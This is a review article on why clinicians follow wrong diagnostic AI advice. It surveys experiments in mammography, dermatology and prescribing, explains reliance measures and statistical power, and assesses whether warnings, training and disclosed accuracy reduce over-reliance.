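# Do warnings, training and disclosed accuracy protect clinicians from wrong AI advice?

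## Why clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyses medical data, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or a written case history, and suggests what is wrong with the patient. In most uses, a clinician sees the suggestion, makes the final decision and is expected to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments show that clinicians often miss these mistakes and sometimes abandon their own correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. Hospitals, vendors and regulators usually respond by warning clinicians that the AI can err, reporting how often it errs, or training the people who use it.

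AI software is widespread, at least in radiology. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane) counts more than 1,100 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The software can also improve cancer detection. In a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading. A safeguard that led clinicians to ignore AI altogether would therefore lose this benefit.

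### Forms of advice and types of error

The simplest AI advice comes from computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which outlines an area of an image that may contain a tumour or another abnormality, often with a score beside it. Other systems assign an image to a category, such as "probably benign". With a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, a clinician types in a case and gets back a diagnosis in text, often with reasons. AI can also work without advising anyone. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that it can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, or sort examinations by expected cancer prevalence. Wrong advice matters most when the AI assists a clinician who sees its output before deciding.

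Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong for the case. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Clinicians make both mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. It also cites studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI.

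Clinicians who over-rely on software make errors of commission, where they act on a wrong suggestion (for instance, ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it), and errors of omission, where they miss something the software failed to flag. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in the same people. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When faulty alerts flagged a safe medicine and left the dangerous one unmarked, the students missed the danger in 78% of scenarios. They also withheld the safe medicine in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts.

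The researchers had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check against a built-in drug reference. The students were not yet doctors, and prescription alerts are simpler than most diagnostic AI. But unlike many later AI studies, the experiment included a condition with no advice, which shows how often people err when they work alone.

### Two experiments in mammography

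In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, a standard scale that guides the next step in a patient's care. Category 0 means that the patient needs more imaging, 1 is a normal result, and 2 is a harmless finding. Category 3 ("probably benign") usually leads to a repeat examination some months later, while 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) usually lead to a biopsy. Category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

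The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them as AI output, which let them decide exactly which cases came with wrong advice. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
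|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the correct category less than half the time. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, an error that leads to needless follow-up and biopsies.

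Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice, and we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misjudged alone. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The experiment does show that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong advice.

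Physicians also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a human. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians in the United States and Canada reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Diagnostic accuracy was much lower when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. About 28% of the radiologists, and 42% of the physicians in internal or emergency medicine, gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

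*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on errors of omission that used a commercial AI product. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham led the team, whose full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. The researchers recruited 10 readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The software outlined any area that it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

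Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. This measures harm more directly than the comparison in the 2023 experiment, because the readers had shown that they could see these tumours without AI.

False alarms had no such effect. On the cases where the AI had marked healthy tissue, specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although the software displayed three outlines on the images. Experienced readers seem able to dismiss a mark they can inspect. However, the readers may simply have become less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would also have moved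 both figures in the directions observed. The design cannot completely rule this out because everyone worked without AI first. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge, including the use of a single vendor's software and readers with little previous experience of AI assistance.

False AI marks can mislead less experienced readers of scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers, found that false marks on brain scans cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

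### Why people defer

To check a suggested diagnosis properly, a clinician has to do much of the work that the suggestion was supposed to save. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. Sánchez hypothesizes that marks are easier to check than text, because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the outlined area, whereas checking a written diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial in the review tested this.

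AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane's group in Milan. The group took a real AI's categories for 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of them by one step without telling the six radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed the altered category in 36% of cases. With heat maps showing which part of the image the AI had weighted, the figure fell to 18%. The heat maps came in the last of three sessions, so practice may account for part of the drop.

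Deferring to the AI also usually gives the right answer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, about one in 44. At that rate, a pathologist who carefully checked every suggestion would nearly always find that the AI was right, and would get little practice at dealing with errors. Only 12 readings (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. Experiments in which a quarter or a third of the advice is wrong can therefore exaggerate how often such harm occurs, though 0.2% of readings is still many patients in a large hospital.

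The way output is presented can also make wrong advice convincing. A score of 87 seems exact, and Pesapane points out that readers may mistake it for an 87% chance of cancer. Text from an LLM is fluent and often includes references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then revisited their answers after seeing an LLM's answer with its cited sources. When the physician had started out right and the LLM was wrong, physicians who judged that no citation supported the LLM's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who judged that at least one citation supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who found a wrong answer persuasive for other reasons may have judged its citations more favourably. Still, a reference that appears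 to support a wrong answer could plausibly mislead even physicians who try to check it.

In the same experiment, physicians would have made more errors if they had rejected all of the LLM's advice. Its help turned 110 wrong answers into right ones and 23 right answers into wrong ones, and overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

Effort and appearance do not explain every case. Some people look at all the information they need and still make mistakes, which Lyell and colleagues describe as "looking but not seeing". The eye-tracking data from the 2026 mammography experiment may be an example of this. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on the image only slightly less often with AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47 times per second), but their sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points.

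### What each safeguard assumes

A general warning is a statement before use that the AI can make mistakes, with no accuracy figure and no indication of which cases it gets wrong. Some products repeat a fixed caution with every answer. Both are based on the assumption that clinicians defer to the AI because they have forgotten, or never fully believed, that it makes mistakes, and that a reminder will make them check the evidence. But distrusting AI advice may not stop clinicians from following it. The radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but were no better at resisting it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still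 accepted half of the wrong ones. A warning to doubt the AI's suggestions is also harder to apply to errors of omission, because the AI has marked nothing for the clinician to question.

Disclosed accuracy, a figure for how often the AI is right or wrong, addresses another supposed cause, which is that clinicians overestimate the system. Someone who believes that an AI is right 99% of the time will rely on it more than someone who knows that the true figure is 80%, and on this view, disclosing the true figure should lead clinicians to trust the AI the right amount. The figure is the same for every patient. By contrast, in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed displaying the probability of each individual output.

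Training is based on the idea that clinicians lack some knowledge or skill, but types of training differ in which gap they try to fill. General courses explain how AI works and where it tends to go wrong, in the hope that people who understand the technology will judge its output better. Failure exposure presents users with actual AI mistakes while they practise the task, on the theory that people check more carefully once a system has misled them. A more specific approach teaches failure patterns, the kinds of case that a given AI gets wrong more often than usual. This can work only if the errors cluster in such cases and the clinician recognises one when it comes up.

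Hospitals adopt these measures partly because they have legal duties to warn and train. Research on older kinds of automation gave little reason to expect the measures to work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Their conclusion is a reason to test the measures on clinicians, but it doesn't settle whether they work in medicine, because most research on automation bias has come from aviation and process control, where the work is largely monitoring.

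## How to tell whether a safeguard works

To find out whether a safeguard works, researchers have to compare clinicians who have it with similar clinicians who use the same AI on the same cases without it, ideally with both groups assigned at random. Otherwise, they can't know what the clinicians would have done without the safeguard. Sánchez points out that a trial by Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, because every physician had already taken an AI course. Wrong advice still misled them, but the trial could not show whether the course had helped.

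A third group that works without AI shows whether clinicians given the safeguard still do worse on the wrong-advice cases than they would have done alone. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute included such a group in their work on warnings. Suppose clinicians get 60% of these cases right alone, 40% with AI, and 55% with AI and a warning. The warning has undone three-quarters of the harm, but the hospital would still do better on these cases without the AI. A study without the third group would show only the rise from 40% to 55%.

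A test of a safeguard also has to measure what clinicians decide. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing that models make things up from catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure. It cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance. A course can therefore raise clinicians' questionnaire scores without changing how often they accept a wrong diagnosis.

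### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Average accuracy can rise even as clinicians become more likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, students' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points overall after they saw the AI's output. It rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

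The share of advice that clinicians accept is no better as a measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no cases. An AI is right on two, and the user follows it on two. If the user rejects the wrong suggestion, all three answers are correct. If the user follows the wrong suggestion and rejects a right one, only one answer is correct. The acceptance rate is 67% either way. So when a study reports only that a warning made people accept less AI advice, we don't know whether the warning helped.

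Two measures devised by Max Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by counting only the cases in which the user and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right. The user answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formal definitions, which amount to the following:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the user ends up correct, out of those where the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
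- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the user ends up correct, out of those where the user's first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. A clinician who always ignores the AI has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and one who always follows its advice has the reverse, so neither figure means much without the other. Researchers don't always report them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how studies measure reliance, found that ten studies reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only eight reported under-reliance separately.

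### The measures in a study of dermatologists

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used both measures with 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years' experience on average. Each dermatologist rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw a sham AI's rating and could revise their own. The AI was wrong on five photographs, and the researchers told everyone at the start that it was 80% accurate.

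RAIR was 10% (139 of 1,384 decisions) and RSR was 86% (487 of 569). The dermatologists rarely changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong. The published counts also give their accuracy before and after the advice:

| Advice | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| All | 5,352 | 63.9% | 64.9% |

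Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7 points. If the researchers had recorded only the final answers, the drop would have looked like about 27 points, because final accuracy was 43.9% on the photographs with wrong advice and 70.5% on the others. But the dermatologists were already 16 points less accurate on the wrong-advice photographs before they saw any advice, because the researchers had picked those photographs at random and happened to get harder ones.

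Wrong advice led dermatologists to abandon 82 correct answers, but they kept 1,245 wrong answers after the AI had given the right one. Relying too little on the AI was therefore the larger problem, and a safeguard that only made these dermatologists more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy. The experiment can't show whether disclosing the 80% figure contributed to their caution, because all of them were told it.

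RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. There were 546 such decisions, almost as many as the 569 that counted towards RSR, and the dermatologists corrected three of them. The measures also require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, which may make them more reluctant to accept it than clinicians who see it from the start.

### Blanket and selective scepticism

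A safeguard can reduce over-reliance through blanket scepticism, where clinicians accept less AI advice whether it is right or wrong, or through selective scepticism, where they reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Only selective scepticism requires clinicians to get better at recognising wrong advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, quantifies this distinction. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In this model, a clinician scores each suggestion for plausibility and accepts those above some threshold. Right suggestions score higher on average, but some wrong ones look convincing, so the two sets of scores overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (This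 differs from the sensitivity of a cancer test.) The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is positive when the clinician tends to reject advice and negative when the clinician tends to accept it.

Both come from the share of right advice that people accept, H, and the share of wrong advice that they accept, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

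The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A warning that only moves the threshold changes c but not d′, which makes clinicians more sceptical of all advice, right or wrong. Making them more sceptical of wrong advice specifically requires a higher d′.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this model on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, four of them from dermatology or colonoscopy and the rest from tasks such as spotting fake videos. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. The published rates from three studies give these approximate values:

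| Study | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 10% | 14% | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 64% | 35% | 0.7 | 0.0 |

In all three studies, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Their willingness to change their answers varied between studies at least as much as this ability did. The physicians who saw an LLM's answer with citations changed their minds far more readily than the dermatologists who saw only a number from the sham AI.

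The dermatologists' negative d′ may come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as incorrect. Lowering a correct rating from 62 to 58 after wrong advice therefore counted as abandoning a correct answer, but raising a rating from 30 to 55 after right advice did not count as adopting the advice. When they measured how far people moved their ratings, they found slightly more movement towards right advice than wrong.

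Interventions can change how readily people follow advice (c) without much improving their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with LLM advice in which all three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the AI.

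Scoring people by whether the advice turned out to be right can count sensible decisions as mistakes. If an AI is correct 95% of the time and nothing about the case looks odd, following it is sensible even when it proves wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. To separate these, the researchers calculate the best result an ideal decision-maker could reach with the same information, then the best result for one who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between these two results is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between the second result and what participants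 actually achieved is the loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow the AI from cases where they shouldn't.

Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. Someone who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy might benefit from seeing the true figure. Someone who knows the figure but still follows the AI in cases where they shouldn't needs something else, perhaps a stronger incentive to examine each case or a better display of the evidence.

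### The break-even rule

A safeguard may be worth using even if it makes clinicians less accurate when the AI is right, as long as it prevents enough errors when the AI is wrong. For example, if an AI is right on 85 of 100 cases, and the clinicians using it are correct on 90% of those 85 and 40% of the other 15, they get 76.5 + 6 = 82.5 cases right.

Suppose a warning makes the clinicians more sceptical. Their accuracy under wrong advice rises from 40% to 55%, but their accuracy under right advice falls from 90% to 85%. Out of 100 cases, they now get 80.5 right (72.25 with right advice and 8.25 with wrong advice), two fewer than before. A safeguard that achieved the same 55% without any loss under right advice would raise the total to 84.75.

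The general rule follows from the number of cases of each kind. Let p be the AI's accuracy, written as a fraction. In every 100 cases, a fall of x percentage points under right advice costs p × x correct answers, and a rise of y points under wrong advice gains (1 − p) × y. The safeguard breaks even when these are equal:

y = x × p/(1 − p)

If an AI is 85% accurate, a safeguard that lowers clinicians' accuracy by one point when the advice is right must raise it by about 5.7 points when the advice is wrong to break even. If the AI is 95% accurate, the required gain is 19 points, so blanket scepticism becomes harder to justify as AI gets more accurate. The warning in the example lowered accuracy by 5 points when the advice was right. It needed to raise accuracy by more than 28 points when the advice was wrong, but raised it by 15.

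A rise in d′ does not guarantee a better total either. If each case is a yes-or-no question, clinicians are correct under right advice when they accept it and correct under wrong advice when they reject it. In the example, d′ then rises from 1.03 to 1.16 with the warning, although the warning does more harm than good. The clinicians become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the stricter criterion outweighs this gain. (If the warning had moved only the criterion, raising accuracy under wrong advice to 55% would have lowered accuracy under right advice to about 82%, for a total of 77.7.) In Berger and colleagues' model, accepting more advice likewise improves the result if the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen it if the person is more accurate.

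The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they often aren't. Suppose all the advice is an all-clear. Accepting a wrong all-clear may mean a missed cancer, while rejecting a right one may mean an unnecessary scan. A hospital that considers the missed cancer four times as bad as the unnecessary scan can divide the required gain by four, so a required gain of 19 points becomes 4.75. It should choose that weight before it sees the results, since almost any safeguard passes if the weight is large enough.

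### Why small studies often find nothing

Only the wrong-advice cases can show whether a safeguard reduces over-reliance, and most studies have few of them. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians, but the physician was right at first and the LLM wrong in only 48 of them. Their RSR of 65% therefore has a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. A comparison of two groups of that size could miss a substantial difference.

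Suppose that a safeguard cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 30% to 20%, a change that most hospitals would welcome. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 290

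That would be enough if every decision came from a different person. But each reader makes several, and some readers defer to the AI more than others, so ten decisions by one reader carry less information than ten by different readers. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one reader's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different readers) to 1 (identical). With m decisions per reader, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each reader makes ten decisions and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 550 wrong-advice decisions, or 56 readers.

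A trial with ten readers per group would have roughly a 22% chance of detecting the same effect, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. Even with 30 wrong-advice cases per reader instead of ten, each group would need 38 readers, and under these assumptions no number of cases could reduce that below 29.

The number of different cases also matters. Peh and colleagues note that a person's score on a performance test depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. Testing hundreds of readers on the same three AI mistakes can show precisely how well a safeguard works for those three, but it might work better or worse for others.

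Showing that a safeguard does no harm when the advice is right is harder still. If an AI is right 85% of the time, a drop of just under two percentage points in clinicians' accuracy under right advice would cancel a ten-point gain under wrong advice. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 right-advice decisions per group, before any allowance for repeated decisions by the same reader. A small trial that reports "no significant loss" under right advice can therefore miss a loss large enough to outweigh the benefit. Sánchez notes that trials of medical AI usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect harm.

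### Artificial error rates and low stakes

Experimenters use AI that is often wrong so that each reader meets enough wrong suggestions without judging hundreds of cases. If the AI were right 95% of the time, each reader would have to judge about 200 cases to meet ten wrong suggestions. At the error rate in the lung pathology trial, about one in 44, each would have to judge about 440.

But a high error rate favours scepticism. The warning in the worked example cost 5 points under right advice and gained 15 under wrong advice. If clinicians responded to it in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, its effect on the total would be as follows:

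| AI accuracy | Points needed under wrong advice per point lost under right advice | Change in correct answers per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | +1.0 |
| 85% | 5.7 | −2.0 |
| 95% | 19 | −4.0 |

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's advice was right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms. In a trial with AI advice that was right this often, the warning would improve clinicians' overall accuracy, but a hospital with a 95% accurate system that adopted the warning on this evidence would lose four correct diagnoses in every 100. A trial's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for hospitals, which should instead take the separate results for right and wrong advice and weight them by the accuracy of their own system.

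Even the separate results may not hold in ordinary use, because people probably respond to how often the AI fails. Participants who see a mistake every few cases, and recognise some of them, may grow wary without any safeguard. The comparison group would then be more careful than ordinary users, and the safeguard would seem to add little. Clinicians whose system is nearly always right have less reason to stay alert, so a warning might have more over-reliance to correct, but they might also forget it sooner.

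The stakes were also lower for the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who judged photographs online, unpaid, with no patient to treat. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. Part of the difference may come from the unusual mix of cases in the laboratory, but the result suggests that experiments can exaggerate how many mistakes clinicians make.

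Low stakes affect everyone in a randomised trial, so they don't by themselves create a difference between the groups, but they can change the size of the difference. A reminder to check the evidence may help people who are making little effort but do nothing for clinicians who already check because a patient's treatment depends on it. In a busy clinic, the reminder may also fail because nobody has time to act on it.

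## Warning clinicians that the AI can be wrong

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to provide, because it takes only a sentence or two, or a short video, before the clinician starts work. The most favourable results come from studies in which people without medical training played clinicians in simplified tasks. The main experiment on radiologists found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

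### Cautions and orders in a mammogram search

In 2023, psychologists at the University of Warwick published three experiments on CAD marks, each with 40 participants who had no training in reading mammograms. The researchers pasted images of breast masses onto normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognise them. Red boxes on some of the mammograms served as the CAD marks. Of the mammograms with a mass, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box elsewhere in the breast, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the mammograms without a mass also had a box.

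In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes "greatly help people find a cancer when it is present", and the other half read that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer if it is incorrectly used". The groups did not differ significantly in the number of masses they missed or false alarms they raised. The caution was weak because it attributed missed cancers to misuse of the boxes and did not state outright that a box could be wrong. The experiment was also small. With 20 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which psychologists would call large.

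The second experiment used much stronger language. The warned group read that people rely on the boxes and fail to search the mammogram properly, and that the boxes are often incorrect. Their instructions ended with "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and were told to use them.

This time, the warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (d = 0.69) and raised fewer false alarms when a box marked healthy tissue (d = 0.72). Cohen's d, which is different from d′, is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Neither estimate is precise. The 95% confidence interval for missed cancers runs from about 0.05 to 1.3, or from almost no effect to a very large one. In the study's Bayesian analysis, the evidence for both reductions was "anecdotal".

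The warned group did not miss more cancers when the box was in the right place, even though they had been told to ignore it. The researchers suggest that a bright red box attracts attention automatically, so people look there first whatever their instructions. This would also explain why wrong boxes still led the warned group into errors, though fewer. But the warning did not significantly change how often participants missed cancers on mammograms with no box.

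Half of the mammograms in the second experiment contained a cancer. The third experiment repeated the second with 1,000 images per person, 10% of them with a cancer. The warned group again raised fewer false alarms (d = 0.96) but no longer missed significantly fewer cancers. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one, and the warning apparently did not overcome this. Cancers are far rarer in real screening, where the Swedish trial found about six per 1,000 women. The reduction in missed cancers, which matters most to patients, is therefore the result least likely to carry over to real screening.

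These experiments had no neutral group. They compared people warned against CAD with people encouraged to use it, so the encouragement may have caused part of the difference. This is a particular problem in the third experiment, where the encouraged group had read that the boxes were accurate. Because so few mammograms contained a cancer, 245 of the 305 boxes (80%) were in the wrong place. The encouraged group's extra false alarms may be due as much to the misleading endorsement as to the lack of a warning.

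The strong message combined a warning with an order, and the researchers did not test the two separately. A hospital that has bought an AI system can hardly tell its staff to ignore it, and it could not truthfully describe a system that is right 95% of the time as "often" incorrect.

### A two-sentence warning

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a milder and more realistic message. Only its second and third experiments concern general warnings, because the first disclosed accuracy figures. Participants recruited online imagined that they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease from tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells indicated the disease for some participants, and a majority of light cells did for others.

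Participants practised until they could apply the rule, then classified 60 samples, each labelled with a sham AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten that had 60% dark cells and 40% light cells. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so that participants wouldn't start with a bad impression of the AI. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which tested whether they would repeat its error on their own.

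Everyone in the second experiment read that diagnostic AI "can help to reduce human error". The warned group also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment used the same messages and added a group that read the warning but received no AI advice. The table shows the error rates on the 60/40 samples, averaged over the two versions of the classification rule.

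| Experiment | Group | People | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Warned | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, no AI at any stage | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning cut errors by roughly 13 percentage points while the AI was on, and by about as much afterwards. The reduction looked larger when the AI labelled healthy samples as diseased (15% errors with the warning, 35% without) than when it labelled diseased samples as healthy (19% with, 24% without). But the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant, and the type of error had no clear effect in the third experiment either.

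The warning had much less effect in the third experiment, a preregistered replication (the researchers published their plan before collecting the data). With the AI on, warned participants had an error rate of 32%, compared with 35% for those who weren't warned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unassisted group's error rate was 4%. Without the warning, the AI raised the error rate by 31 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by about a tenth.

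In the third experiment, once the AI was off, the difference between warned and unwarned people was in the expected direction (15% against 24%) but not significant. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning gave some protection, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, whereas the unwarned group did. But that doesn't establish that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other.

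The two experiments don't really contradict each other, because both estimates are imprecise. If we combine the results with the AI on, giving more weight to the more precise experiment, the warning reduced errors by about 9 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). The warning probably has a modest effect on this task and doesn't prevent most of the harm.

The warning also seems to have done little harm when the AI was right. In the third experiment, participants with AI advice got nearly all of the other samples right, warned or not. Across all 60 samples, both groups with AI made about four mistakes on average, while the unassisted group made two. The AI didn't help these participants, even with a warning, because they could do the task well by themselves.

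The warning may have had a weak effect partly because participants soon found out for themselves that the AI could be wrong. At the end of the third experiment, 81% of unwarned participants with AI said they had noticed mistakes in its advice, compared with 85% of warned participants. The gap was wider in the second experiment (82% against 93%), where the warning worked better.

### Videos for radiologists

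In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested warnings on 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist read 15 mammograms online and gave each of the 30 breasts a BI-RADS category. A sham AI suggested a category for every breast, and eight of its 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. The radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion, which they did for 84% of the mammograms.

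The researchers assigned the radiologists at random to seven groups in two studies. The three groups in the first study saw different amounts of explanation with the AI's suggestions. The second study, which tested warnings, had four groups:

- One group watched a video about the "pitfalls and limitations" of AI in medical diagnosis.
- One watched a video about its effectiveness and potential.
- One watched a video that covered both.
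- One watched no video.

The videos featured experts in medical AI and imaging, and the researchers meant them to resemble how radiologists hear about AI in real life. All four groups could also open a heat map and a chart that seemed to explain each suggestion.

Across both studies, the radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The four groups in the video study did not differ significantly in diagnostic errors. The researchers suggest that a general message about AI had little influence compared with the image, the heat map and the AI's suggestion on the radiologist's screen.

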